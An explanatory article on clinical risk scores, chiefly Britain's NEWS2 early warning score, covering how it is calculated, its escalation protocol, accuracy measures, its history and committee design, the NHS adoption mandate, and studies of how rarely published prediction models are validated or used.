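# Why clinical risk scores are seldom adopted, and what clinician engagement changes

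## What a clinical risk score is and what it means to adopt one

A clinical risk score is a number that shows how likely a patient is to die, get worse or have a particular disease. A member of staff or a computer calculates it from several facts about the patient, such as age, pulse, blood results and past illnesses. Risk scores are a type of prediction model, a term that covers any formula or algorithm, including machine-learning models, that estimates a patient's probability of an outcome from several pieces of data. A risk score has a simple output, often a sum of points that a nurse can add up on paper. Clinicians use these tools to help decide which patients need an X-ray, closer monitoring or a move to intensive care.

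Researchers have published thousands of clinical risk scores. Cowley, Farewell and colleagues point out in *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (2019) that many predict the same outcome, or serve the same kind of patient, as an existing model. Hospitals use few of these scores, and some that staff calculate every day have little effect on treatment.

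### The arithmetic of NEWS2

The National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2) is the standard early warning score in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Early warning scores are risk scores, usually based on vital signs, that are meant to show when a hospital patient is getting worse. For NEWS2, staff use six measurements they already take. They give each one 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from the normal range, and add 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen. The total ranges from 0 to 20. The point table comes from the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). A committee set the points by adjusting the weights of earlier scores based on clinical opinion. The last column of the table shows how an invented patient would score.

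| Measurement | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points | Example patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 9–11 | 21–24 | 8 or fewer; 25 or more | 22: 2 points |
| Oxygen saturation, scale 1 (%) | 96 or more | 94–95 | 92–93 | 91 or less | 94: 1 point |
| Oxygen saturation, scale 2 (%) | 88–92; 93 or more on air | 86–87; 93–94 on oxygen | 84–85; 95–96 on oxygen | 83 or less; 97 or more on oxygen | does not apply |
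| Air or extra oxygen | Air | – | Oxygen | – | Air: 0 points |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 101–110 | 91–100 | 90 or less; 220 or more | 105: 1 point |
| Pulse (beats per minute) | 51–90 | 41–50; 91–110 | 111–130 | 40 or less; 131 or more | 112: 2 points |
| Consciousness | Alert | – | – | Newly confused, responding only to voice or pain, or unresponsive | Alert: 0 points |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.1–38.0 | 35.1–36.0; 38.1–39.0 | 39.1 or more | 35.0 or less | 38.5: 1 point |

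The total is 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 7, which puts the patient in the highest band, even though none of the seven entries earns 3 points or is alarming on its own. This is the reason for adding them up. The Royal College of Physicians notes that a patient can reach 12, and be in great danger, without a single extreme value.

The same arithmetic means that a small change in a measurement near a cutoff can alter the total. With a pulse of 110 instead of 112, this patient would score 6 and fall into a lower band. The total would also be 6 if a doctor had put the patient on scale 2, which is for people whose lungs fail to clear carbon dioxide and for whom doctors aim for a lower oxygen saturation. The table has no row for age, diagnosis or other illnesses.

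### From the number to an action

A total of 7 changes a patient's care only if someone has a duty to respond to it. An escalation protocol creates that duty by setting out who must do what, and how soon, at each level. In the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), a score of 0 requires repeat measurements within 12 hours. At 1 to 4, a registered nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to measure more often or call for help. A 3 on any one measurement requires hourly checks and a review by the patient's own medical team. A total of 5 or 6 requires hourly checks and an urgent assessment by someone competent in acute illness.

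At a score of 7, the nurse must immediately tell the medical team, including someone at least as senior as a specialist registrar, a doctor well into specialist training. A team with critical-care skills, including advanced airway management, then makes an emergency assessment. Staff monitor the patient's vital signs continuously, and the doctors consider moving the patient to a high-dependency or intensive care unit.

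Cowley and colleagues borrow from Reilly and Evans a distinction between assistive and directive rules. An assistive rule gives the clinician only a probability, on the assumption that better predictions will lead to better decisions. A directive rule also recommends a test or treatment based on the result. One assistive formula in their review predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. It adds 1.27 for female sex, 0.65 for a history of such nausea or of motion sickness, 0.72 for not smoking and 0.78 for opioid painkillers after the operation. (A weight of 0.72 roughly doubles the odds.) The function 1/(1 + e^−x) then converts the sum, together with a constant, into a probability. The anaesthetist decides what to do for a patient at 60%. The Ottawa Ankle Rule is a directive rule for deciding which injured ankles to X-ray. Before it was introduced, emergency doctors ordered many X-rays for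 ankles that most of them thought were unbroken. The rule reduced the number of X-rays, and in one survey 70% of Canadian and British emergency clinicians said they used it frequently.

NEWS2 is assistive when staff use only its point table and directive when they also use its escalation protocol. With the protocol, clinicians can still use their own judgment. The Royal College of Physicians calls the score an aid to clinical assessment, wants worried clinicians to escalate whatever the score, and asks staff who decide not to act on a score to record why.

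The directive half is also less well supported than the point table. Holland and Kellett (2023), in *The United Kingdom's National Early Warning Score*, observe that the protocol came from expert opinion and took no account of the workload it would create. The protocol sends the most junior staff to the mildest cases, and they ask what evidence there is that mild changes in vital signs need less skill to explain than severe ones. A high total also doesn't show what is wrong, so the doctor who arrives has to go back to the individual measurements to see which ones raised it.

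### Models that run inside the electronic record

Other early warning scores are calculated automatically, such as the Epic Deterioration Index, which the American records company Epic supplies with its software. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes Stanford Hospital's version, which uses 31 items in the electronic record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. This produces 96 scores a day, whereas a ward nurse might produce four or five. When the score reaches 65, the software alerts the patient's nurse and doctor, who then hold a short structured discussion with a checklist. The hospital made the index directive by adding this arrangement to what would otherwise be an assistive score on a screen.

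The index is a regression formula, like the one for nausea but larger. Newer models, such as the one in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, use gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left. A nurse who doubts the result of either kind of model can't check it by hand, as she can with NEWS2.

When these systems update, they recalculate the patient's score as new data arrive, using a formula that stays the same until somebody revises it. A newly calculated score may still use a blood pressure taken six hours earlier.

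### What the accuracy figures measure

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, or area under the curve, which some papers call the c-statistic. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

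The figure depends on which scores the researchers count. *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* (Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues, 2022) tested how well NEWS2 predicted death or unplanned intensive care within 24 hours at a large Birmingham hospital. The AUC was 0.78 using only the first score of each patient's day and 0.85 using every score. Staff had measured patients about nine times in the day before such an event, compared with an average of 4.5 times a day, so the higher figure gives more weight to patients somebody was probably already worried about.

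Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 10 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome. A model can rank patients well and still predict twice the true risk for everyone. Calibration in this sense doesn't apply to NEWS2, because it produces points rather than probabilities, and the risk at a given total depends on the patients and the outcome. For example, the Royal College of Physicians reports that 13.3% of emergency patients with sepsis whose first score was 7 or 8 died within 30 days. In Birmingham, 4.0% of first daily scores of 7 or more were followed by death or intensive care within 24 hours.

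That 4.0% (153 of 3,824 alerts) is the positive predictive value, the share of alerts followed by the predicted outcome. Some of the other 96% were still useful. If a high score leads to treatment that prevents the patient from collapsing, the correct warning is counted as a false one, which is called intervention bias. Holland and Kellett compare NEWS to a fire alarm, which people should judge by the fires it helps to put out rather than by how many buildings burn down after it rings. A separate measure, net benefit, puts a weight on the harm of the alerts that were wasted.

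External validation tests a model on patients from a different place or period than the patients used to build it. Impact assessment tests whether using the model changes decisions, outcomes or costs. Cowley and colleagues use the two to define levels of evidence. With rare exceptions, a model without external validation is unfit for use on patients. A model that succeeds in one new setting can be used cautiously on similar patients, and one that succeeds in varied settings can be used with confidence in its predictions. Only an impact assessment justifies using a model as a rule for treatment.

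### The steps from publication to benefit

Seven things must happen for a risk score to help a patient. Researchers publish it, someone validates it on new patients, a hospital installs it, staff or software calculate it, someone who can act on the result sees it, that person acts, and the patient does better than they otherwise would have. Validation shows whether the score is accurate, the next four steps determine whether it is used, and the last step is the benefit itself. An accurate score may still go unused, or be used without helping patients.

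Adoption can fall short at any stage, from choosing a score to acting on it. NHS England mandated NEWS2 for adults in acute hospitals in 2019, but by 2021 only 64.5% of hospitals had taken it up, according to Holland and Kellett; the rest preferred other scores. Where a score is in place, staff may not calculate it. *Implementation and evaluation of obstetric early warning systems in tertiary care hospitals* reports that staff in the Nigerian hospitals it covered recorded all the vital signs at least once a day for over 89% of the women, but calculated a score that often for only 51%. Of the 180 women whose scores indicated that they should see a doctor, 70 did. Staff also make mistakes when adding up scores on paper. A study by Kolic and colleagues, cited in the review *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, found wrong NEWS totals in 18.9% of patients.

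Whoever sees a score must still judge whether to act on it. In *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2*, Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues (2024) followed 765 admissions to respiratory wards in Nottingham, all of patients whom staff had flagged at least once for possible deterioration. On evenings, nights and weekends, these patients had 8,971 scores of 5 or more, and an urgent medical review followed 586 of them (6.5%).

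The remainder should not be counted as failures, because many people with lung disease score high on an ordinary day, some already had a treatment plan, and hospitals may allow senior ward nurses to cancel an alert. The nurses were also using information that the score leaves out. NEWS2 gives 2 points for any amount of extra oxygen, but a patient whose need for oxygen had just risen was more likely to get a review than one who was stable on the same amount. About 15% of urgent reviews were for patients who scored below 5. Reviews at a score of exactly 5 led to a change of treatment least often, in 38% of cases, and Gonem and colleagues suspect that the protocol prompted many of these when no nurse was really worried.

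In *Unplanned transfers from wards to intensive care units*, Torvik, Nymo and colleagues (2025) worked backwards from the records of 264 emergency transfers to higher-level care in a Norwegian hospital that uses NEWS. In 38% of transfers, the patient's score had not reached 5 in the preceding day. In another 31%, the score had been high for more than a day, so it was not a new warning. They conclude that something other than NEWS was probably the main influence on the decision in 69% of transfers. They inferred this from timing, since nobody asked the doctors, and a score that stays high for three days can still make a doctor less reluctant to transfer a patient. But their conclusion is consistent with the Nottingham figures.

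Adoption, then, means regular use of a model in the care it was meant for, and a score can be routinely recorded without being adopted. During the study by Pankhurst and colleagues in Birmingham, staff had to record NEWS2 in the hospital's electronic record, and the analysis drew on more than 1.1 million scores, but the hospital's automatic alerts still used an older score. This helped the researchers, because NEWS2 was prompting few treatments that could prevent the outcomes it predicted. The Royal College of Physicians reports that most NHS hospitals use the original NEWS and that over 122,000 staff have been trained in it, but these figures measure installation and training and are little evidence of how the score affects decisions.

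Clinicians can adopt a score without always doing what it recommends. A nurse who sees a score of 7, knows that the patient has been at 7 all week, and writes down why she isn't calling anyone has used the score as its makers intended. Her entries look the same in a database as those of a nurse who isn't using the score and fills it in only because the software won't let her close the page.

Even a score that staff follow faithfully may not help patients. In *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026) searched for every study that compared patient outcomes with and without NEWS. They found 20, compared with a very large number on its accuracy. Pooling 11 of the 20, they estimated that the odds of dying in hospital were about a fifth lower where staff used the score (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.94), but rated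 the certainty of that result as low. Seventeen of the 20 compared outcomes before and after a hospital introduced NEWS, with no control group, so they could not separate the score's effect from that of other improvements over the same period. Seven tested NEWS together with other changes, such as a rapid response team (critical-care staff who come to the ward) or training in how to report a deteriorating patient, so the score itself may explain only a small part of any fall in deaths in those hospitals.

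## How hospital scores were built, and by whom

Clinicians did most of the work of building the best-known hospital risk scores, although a common explanation for unused scores is that their makers left clinical teams out. This work included choosing the measurements, setting the points for each one, and deciding what staff should do at a given total. The clinicians who did it were seldom the ones who take the measurements on the ward.

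### Newborn babies and intensive care

Virginia Apgar, an anaesthetist in New York, published a score for newborn babies in 1953. One minute after birth, the baby gets 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and colour. She picked signs that someone in the delivery room could judge quickly, and weighted them equally without statistical fitting. The score had no escalation protocol and hardly needed one, because the person scoring the baby stood beside people who could resuscitate it. Hospitals around the world still record the score, although staff now start resuscitation without waiting for it.

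Intensive care doctors built the next well-known family of scores. William Knaus and colleagues in Washington published APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) in 1981, with 34 measurements that a panel of specialists had chosen and weighted by judgment. APACHE II, in 1985, cut the list to 12 and added points for age and long-term illness. Later developers relied more on statistics, using regression to choose the variables for the Mortality Probability Model and to set the weights in APACHE III and in the second version of the Simplified Acute Physiology Score, a competing European score.

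None of these scores came with a recommended action. Holland and Kellett note that the APACHE scores use data collected over 24 hours, and that hospitals use them to compare intensive care units, not to predict what will happen to one patient. Hospitals add up the patients' predicted risks and compare the total with the number of deaths. If a unit's 400 patients have risks that add up to 80 expected deaths and 68 of them die, the ratio of 0.85 suggests that the unit did better than the hospitals that supplied the model's data, although nobody could have identified in advance which patients would die. Researchers can use the same totals to check that two groups in a trial were equally ill.

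A predicted risk of 40% is much less useful at the bedside. By the time the APACHE II total is ready, doctors have made their most urgent decisions. The delay can't be the whole reason, since staff can calculate one version of the Mortality Probability Model on admission. A patient in intensive care already has continuous monitoring and a specialist nearby, so staff don't call in anyone new when the score is high. The score also doesn't indicate which treatment to change.

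### The first early warning scores

A patient on an ordinary ward can get worse for hours without such a specialist nearby. Morgan, Williams and Wright published the first early warning score in 1997 to deal with this. According to Holland and Kellett, they based it on APACHE II, but they used the points for a different purpose. In a reader's letter replying to The BMJ's *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* (2020), Morgan and Wright, both doctors, explain that they wanted inexperienced front-line staff to be able to get an expert to the bedside. Once the total reached an agreed threshold, an experienced clinician had to come in person. A rising total also mattered, whatever its level. They insist that they never meant the score to predict who would die, and that simple bedside measurements couldn't do so.

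Other hospitals soon altered the Early Warning Score. By 1999 one British group had tried a modified score on 206 surgical patients. The best-known altered version is the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS). Subbe, Kruger and colleagues tested it on 709 emergency admissions to a 56-bed unit at a district hospital in Wrexham (*Validation of a modified Early Warning Score in medical admissions*, 2001). Most of the team worked in that hospital's departments of medicine and critical care. They checked whether the score picked out patients who went on to die, have a cardiac arrest or move to a higher level of care, so within four years of Morgan's paper, researchers were judging an alarm by how well it predicted outcomes.

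*A national early warning score for acutely ill patients*, an editorial in the BMJ, reports that most British hospitals had developed their own score, many of them after a national review of critical care. The Royal College of Physicians found that these scores used different measurements and weights, sometimes within one hospital, and that few hospitals had tested theirs. A nurse who changed wards might have to learn a new chart on which the same threshold meant something else. Local clinicians had a lot of say in these scores, and the college considered the resulting variation dangerous.

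Portsmouth's hospital had a large store of measurements that the others lacked. Its staff recorded vital signs in an electronic system called VitalPAC, which by 2008 held 198,755 sets from 35,585 consecutive emergency medical patients. David Prytherch, Gary Smith and colleagues used them to build the VitalPAC Early Warning Score (ViEWS), published in 2010. It ranked patients by their risk of dying within 24 hours better than 33 other scores did, with an AUC of 0.88. Kellett and Kim then tested a version without the consciousness item on 75,419 admissions in Thunder Bay, Canada (*Validation of an abbreviated Vitalpac™ Early Warning Score (ViEWS)*, 2011). Its AUC for death within 48 hours of admission was 0.93 overall and 0.89 among medical patients, so the score's accuracy was not limited to Portsmouth's patients.

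ViEWS came from a database, but Smith was a consultant in critical care.

### How a committee made NEWS

In 2007 a Royal College of Physicians task force called for one score for the whole NHS. Its chairman, Bryan Williams, went on to lead the committee that produced NEWS. He later wrote that designing the score was fairly easy, and that the hard part was persuading the champions of existing scores to give them up. In his preface to the 2012 report he put this down partly to being an outsider to the subject, which let him see the advantage of "everybody using the same system".

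A May 2012 draft of the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS)* describes who decided what. The committee took its six vital signs from a guideline by NICE, which issues clinical guidance to the NHS. Smith, a committee member, presented ViEWS, and the others slightly adjusted its weights based on clinical opinion. The 2 points for extra oxygen came from an analysis by Smith and Prytherch. The committee left out age because it thought the link between age and the body's response to illness was too complex for a fixed number of points.

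To set the thresholds of 5 and 7, the members looked at how many alerts each total would generate and how well it predicted death in hospital. They decided by consensus that a score of 3 on any single measurement should be treated as seriously as a total of 5.

NEWS is therefore a hybrid, and its report is inconsistent about where the weights came from. The preface credits the Portsmouth analysis, while the chapter on scoring credits the members' clinical opinion. Smith and Prytherch then compared NEWS with 33 other scores and found that it performed best. They used the same 198,755 sets of measurements that had shaped ViEWS, which gave NEWS an advantage. Stronger evidence for NEWS came later, when other groups tested it elsewhere.

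Portsmouth's hospital trust had developed VitalPAC jointly with a company and had a royalty agreement with it, and Smith's wife owned a small share of the company. The committee published these financial interests and decided that he could stay.

The Royal College of Physicians lists 18 committee members in the published version, besides an administrator. They included five nurses and a patient representative, who was a safety engineer by trade. The nurses were consultants, leaders of critical care networks or, in one case, responsible for developing practice in acute medicine. Nobody is listed as a ward staff nurse, a healthcare assistant or a junior doctor, although people in these jobs fill in the chart and answer most of the early calls. The committee did send its draft to a wide range of national organisations for comment.

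Users had more influence on the 2017 revision. The college had invited feedback, and the review group included a representative of trainee doctors. The college made the rule about a single 3 much weaker after an analysis of a large set of patient data. Compared with calling for help only at a total of 5, the rule would have increased the workload by 40% and caught just 3% more of the patients who came to harm. The college also replaced the chart's red, amber and green, which didn't suit staff with red-green colour blindness.

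The largest change was for patients with chronic lung disease. The 2012 committee knew that some of them would trigger alerts in their usual state, and accepted this because a competent doctor could override the score. Many users objected after the launch, and there was concern that the score might encourage staff to give these patients too much oxygen. Specialists from the British Thoracic Society helped to design a separate oxygen scale. Holland and Kellett report that the revision made NEWS more complicated, less sensitive and slightly worse at prediction overall, with no gain for the patients it was meant to help. Clinicians' involvement in this change didn't make the score more accurate, though those figures wouldn't necessarily show whether oxygen was used more safely.

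### What experts and statistics get wrong

Experts who set a score's weights by judgment can misjudge what is normal for acutely ill patients. In *Centile-based Early Warning Scores derived from statistical distributions of vital signs* (2011), Tarassenko, Clifton and colleagues argue that clinicians base their idea of normal on healthy young people. They collected 64,622 hours of bedside monitor readings from 863 acutely ill patients in Britain and the United States. The patients' breathing rate averaged 18.6 breaths a minute, with a standard deviation of 5.3. A rate of 24 was therefore within the ordinary range for these patients, though most scores of the time gave it many points.

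Their alternative gives points for readings that are unusual among hospital patients. A reading in the most extreme 1% at either end gets 3 points, the next 4% gets 2, and the next 5% gets 1. Oxygen saturation, where only low values matter, has its own cutoffs. The table compares this score with NEWS2 for the invented patient who scored 7 in the previous section.

| Measurement | Range for 0 points, NEWS2 | Range for 0 points, centile score | Example patient | NEWS2 points | Centile points |
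| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breaths per minute | 12–20 | 14–25 | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| Pulse (beats per minute) | 51–90 | 64–104 | 112 | 2 | 1 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 111–219 | 102–154 | 105 | 1 | 0 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 96 or more | 94 or more | 94 | 1 | 0 |

On these four measurements, the patient gets 6 points from NEWS2, enough for an urgent review, and 1 from the centile score, which triggers an alert at a total of 4 or a 3 on any one measurement. A patient with a systolic pressure of 190 and nothing else wrong would get no points from NEWS2 but would trigger an alert on the centile score. Both scores use sensible-looking cutoffs chosen by competent people, but they flag different patients for a doctor's attention.

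The centile method treats whatever was common among the patients it was built on as normal, but those patients were all at high risk, and fast breathing may have been common among them because they were so ill. Tarassenko and colleagues also acknowledge that their data contain few young patients, whose bodies may respond differently.

Tarassenko and colleagues also object to fitting the weights to outcomes, which lets the data determine how dangerous a slow pulse or a low blood pressure is, because treatment changes the outcomes. If a nurse notices that a patient's blood pressure has dropped to 88, a doctor gives fluids, and the patient recovers, the database records a pressure of 88 followed by survival. With enough such cases, 88 looks fairly safe in the data, and the fitting procedure gives it fewer points. The next patient with that reading may not trigger an alert, and so may not get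 the fluids. This is intervention bias again, but here it affects the formula itself, and it does the most damage for signs that good staff already act on.

It is hard to say how often this happens. In Tarassenko and colleagues' data, 3.4% of patients died, and they reason that most survivors with very abnormal readings must have recovered because of treatment. They assume, without testing it, that stable patients almost never have such readings. They also point out that death and transfer to intensive care are late events. A score that predicts these events well may not be good at detecting the start of a decline, when there is more time to help.

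### Scores from electronic records

A nurse can add up seven small numbers on a paper chart, but a computer can handle larger formulas. Researchers began to derive these from patient records once hospitals kept them electronically. Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues searched for every study that had built or externally validated an early warning score for general adult inpatients. Their 2020 review, *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients*, covered 95 articles, 34 of which described a new score. Developers used statistical methods to build 29 of these scores. Three others, including NEWS, came from expert consensus, and two were modifications of older scores.

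Of the 29 statistical scores, 21 came from existing records. The largest study drew on 649,418 patients or admissions, and one final model used 35 variables. Four teams used machine learning, and several later models of that kind compete with NEWS. The choice of variables in such work depends heavily on what the hospital records. The hospital that installs the model usually decides separately how staff should respond to it, as with the Stanford alert and its checklist.

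Clinicians have built some of the scores that come from existing records. John Kellett, the physician who co-wrote the review of NEWS with Holland, derived two scores from the records of Irish patients. But a retrospective study doesn't require anyone to involve the ward, so a team can build a score from measurements that nurses took years earlier and publish it without consulting a nurse.

### The BMJ review and the replies to it

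Gerry and colleagues focused mainly on the quality of the studies and rated all 95 at high risk of bias. They used a checklist with 23 questions in four areas, and a study had to pass in every area to count as low risk. The choice of predictors was sound in 91% of studies, but the analysis was at high risk of bias in 98%.

Many studies were too small. A quarter of those that built a score had fewer than six patients with the outcome for each variable considered. With so few patients, a formula fits chance patterns in the sample and predicts less accurately for new patients. The recommended minimum for external validation is 100 patients who had the outcome, but a quarter of the validation studies had fewer than 35.

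Another weakness was how studies handled missing measurements, most commonly by discarding incomplete records. Staff may not have recorded a patient's blood pressure because the patient seemed well, or because they were busy treating someone severely ill, so the remaining patients are not a representative sample. Statisticians prefer multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with plausible values and carries the uncertainty into the result. No study used it to build a score, and only one used it to validate one.

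Researchers checked discrimination in 69 of the 84 validation studies but calibration in only 15 (13, according to the abstract). Some of that gap was unavoidable because calibration doesn't apply to scores that give only points, such as NEWS. None of the 95 studies calculated net benefit. Only nine of the 23 scores that came from prediction modelling had a complete published formula, so outsiders couldn't properly test the rest.

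A high risk of bias means that a score's reported accuracy may be too high, but it doesn't prove that the score works badly. NEWS had been through 40 external validations by then, second only to MEWS with 43. Peter Watkinson, one of the reviewers, had also helped to build the centile score, which was rated the same as the others. NIHR, the English health research funder, noted in its summary that the review did not cover NEWS2.

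Gerry and colleagues' warning that poor scores could harm patients drew the angriest of the replies The BMJ published. Its writers, who describe themselves as practising clinicians, call the warning alarmist and point out that the review contains no evidence of harm. They say the college never wanted "medicine by numbers". They also object to the label of consensus, because the college had tested NEWS on a large hospital database before launching it.

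Their main defence is that a shared standard is valuable in itself. If an ambulance crew, an emergency department and a ward all use NEWS, a paramedic can say "seven" and everyone knows roughly what it means. The NHS can train staff once instead of retraining them when they change hospitals. The writers also say that nurses feel more able to raise concerns. These benefits don't depend on NEWS having the best possible weights, and a slightly better score that only one hospital uses could well be worth less.

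This is a good argument for having a single score, but it does little to show that this score's weights are right. A national standard also repeats any mistake in the weights everywhere. The letter credits standardisation with a large improvement in safety, but the evidence for that is mostly the uncontrolled before-and-after comparisons that Scott and colleagues rated as low certainty.

Morgan and Wright defended early warning scores on different grounds, arguing that the reviewers had applied the wrong test because the score was meant to summon help, not to predict outcomes. In 2007, in a passage that Holland and Kellett quote, they had proposed counting the patients who avoided intensive care, cardiac arrest or death because staff used the score. This is a fair test of an alarm, but a much harder one, because it requires an impact assessment with a proper comparison group. The question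 of whether it was already too late to run such trials came up in another letter to the BMJ.

### Adoption by mandate

The college gave the NEWS charts away and offered free online training. By 2017 it reported that over 75% of NHS hospitals had the score, before any central directive and without dedicated funding. It thought the most likely reason was that clinicians had led the project. But hospitals were also under some outside pressure, because NICE had recommended a system of this kind since 2007 and hospital inspectors had come to treat the use of NEWS as a mark of quality.

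The order to adopt the score came with NEWS2. In *Update on roll-out of the National Early Warning Score 2*, a paper for the NHS's National Quality Board, Sookee and Spencer (2018) describe how national bodies promoted adoption. The board endorsed NEWS2 for all hospital settings in 2017. National bodies then included the change in a scheme that pays hospitals for reducing serious infections, and planned to add it to the measures they used to assess local purchasers of care. NHS Improvement's *Patient Safety Alert adoption of NEWS2* (2018) gave hospital and ambulance trusts, the organisations that run these services, until 21 June 2018 to name a NEWS2 champion, set up a committee reporting to the board and draw up a plan. The target for full adoption was March 2019.

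The mandate seems to have changed less than one might expect. A survey that Sookee and Spencer cite found that about 75% of acute trusts used NEWS before the alert. Afterwards, 64.5% of hospitals had NEWS2 in 2021, according to Holland and Kellett, while Patient Safety Learning, a charity, reports it in 76% of acute trusts and every ambulance trust. The counts are not directly comparable, because the later ones exclude hospitals that kept the 2012 version of NEWS. They suggest that the mandate mostly moved hospitals already using NEWS to the new version, and that few hospitals that preferred another score switched. It may have had more effect in the ambulance services, for which the national bodies had no baseline figure when the campaign began.

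The alert also shows the limits of a mandate. NHS Improvement illustrates the danger with a patient who scored 8 at two in the afternoon. Staff recorded no medical review. They took one more set of measurements at half past four, which gave a score of 2, and found the patient unresponsive at a quarter past nine, shortly after a move to another ward. The first score was already high enough to call for a review, so a different chart would not have brought a doctor.

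### Whether clinical teams were left out

Clinicians devised or helped to write some of the most widely used scores in medicine, so a failure to consult them does not explain in general why scores fail. An anaesthetist devised the Apgar score, intensive care specialists devised APACHE, and hospital doctors devised the first early warning score and MEWS. Critical care nurses helped to write NEWS, which still has the gaps between score and response that researchers found in Nottingham and Norway.

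The clinicians who built NEWS were mostly senior doctors and nurse leaders, many of them from the critical care and outreach services that ward staff call for help. They had a professional interest in being called early. In their introduction to the 2012 report, two of the nurse members, Lesley Durham and Rachel Binks, welcome the attention it brings to outreach teams and want hospitals to make those teams available around the clock. Ward nurses had other concerns, such as how long an extra set of hourly measurements takes when they have ten patients to look after. Holland and Kellett's complaint that the escalation protocol ignored workload is consistent with the committee's membership, though a list of names doesn't show what the members knew or argued for.

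Sending a finished draft to national organisations is a limited form of clinician engagement, because people can object only after others have settled the measurements, the weights and the response. Co-design would have given ward staff a share in those decisions. None of the histories of these scores describes a comparison of the two approaches, so they can't show that co-design would have improved the response to NEWS.

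Involvement in design can also achieve only so much if the ward has no time to learn the score. In Cape Town, researchers tested a local version of MEWS, designed by a group of experts, against ordinary observation charts. They reported in a letter to the BMJ that nurses using the score called for help for 2 of 45 patients with abnormal vital signs, compared with 11 of 81 on the ordinary charts. The numbers are too small to rule out chance. The researchers attributed the result partly to incomplete training, which many of the nurses never finished because the wards could not spare them.

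## Follow-up studies: what becomes of published models

The scores with well-recorded histories are mostly those that hospitals adopted, so these histories can't show how often published models succeed. In *Prognostic models*, a BMJ commentary, Wyatt and Altman (1995) asked whether prognostic models were useful to doctors or soon forgotten. Researchers were publishing hundreds a year, but doctors routinely used only a few for difficult decisions. Wyatt and Altman gave two examples of those few, the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades how deeply unconscious a patient is, and APACHE III. APACHE III is a doubtful example, since hospitals use the APACHE scores mainly to compare intensive care units.

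Wyatt and Altman thought doctors rejected models for lack of credibility and lack of evidence. They divided the evidence into accuracy, generality and effectiveness, which together with credibility make four conditions for use.

A credible model needs only data that doctors can collect reliably and in time, and its developers have tested every variable a clinician would think relevant. Doctors can see how it works and easily calculate the result. It avoids arbitrary cutoffs, because a melanoma 3.9 mm thick is almost as dangerous as one 4 mm thick. Wyatt and Altman considered neural networks less suitable for clinical use because doctors can't see how the networks reach a prediction.

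To be accurate enough, a model has to be well calibrated and predict at least as well as the doctors who would use it. To be general, it needs external validation and clearly defined inputs. Even "age" could mean age at the first symptoms, at diagnosis or on the day of the prediction. For effectiveness, they wanted controlled trials of how the predictions affect decisions or patients, just as nobody would prescribe a drug based on laboratory tests alone.

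Some of these demands conflict. The bands that make NEWS2 easy to add up also give it arbitrary cutoffs.

Wyatt and Altman based the conditions on their own views and did not survey doctors. They suggested low uptake might reflect "healthy scepticism" about untested technology. If so, the models doctors use should be the ones with good evidence behind them. The first study to look at this across all of medicine appeared 30 years later.

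### How many models researchers have published

There are too many articles on new models to count one by one, so Arshi, Smits and colleagues (2025) estimated the total from a sample in *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models*. They searched two medical databases for 1995 to 2020 and retrieved 5,727,643 records. From these they drew 410 at random for each year, 10,660 in all, and found 222 articles that developed or updated a model with more than one predictor. Of the 222, 109 used standard regression and 113 used other methods, including machine learning.

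To estimate the total number of articles, the team multiplied the share of sampled records that qualified by the number of records in the search, then divided by the search's sensitivity, the proportion of relevant articles it was likely to find (98.2%). For regression models, the crude calculation is 109 / 10,660 × 5,727,643 / 0.982, or about 60,000 articles. The published estimate is higher, at 82,772 (95% confidence interval 65,313 to 100,231), because the team weighted each year by its number of records, and years with more records tended to have a larger share of articles on models.

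Adding the other methods brought the total to 147,714. The team then extended the trend back to 1950 and forward to 2024, which gave 248,431, so about two-fifths of that figure is extrapolation. The figure counts articles, and one article can present several models. *Tufts PACE Clinical Predictive Model Registry* (Wessler, Paulus and colleagues, 2017), for example, listed 1,083 cardiovascular models from 747 articles. The team's search also covered only English and used terms chosen before machine learning became popular, so the true total may be higher.

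In *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, Alpers and Westphal (2026) ran a keyword search of PubMed titles and abstracts for articles that developed or validated a model. They found 33 from 2001 and 4,354 from 2025. Arshi, Smits and colleagues put recent output much higher, at about 10,000 a year for regression models alone, but both methods show steep growth.

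Many of these models serve the same purpose. *End-of-life prognostic models in advanced cancer*, a July 2026 review, found 77 models, many of them for similar patients and outcomes. More than 900 models exist for breast cancer, and Clift (2025), in *How Outcome Prediction Could Aid Clinical Practice*, cites a review that rated virtually all of them at high risk of bias.

### Following 109 articles

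Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025), in *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, followed up the 109 regression articles from the sample. In February 2022 they searched two citation databases for publications that cited any of them. They screened the 5,821 results for external validations and impact assessments.

Researchers later validated a model from 18 of the 109 articles (17%), typically about three years after publication. For ten of the 18, people who had not helped build the model did at least one of the validations. One model accounted for 25 of the 66 validation articles. Including external validations reported in the original articles, 25 of the 109 articles (23%) had a model with some external test.

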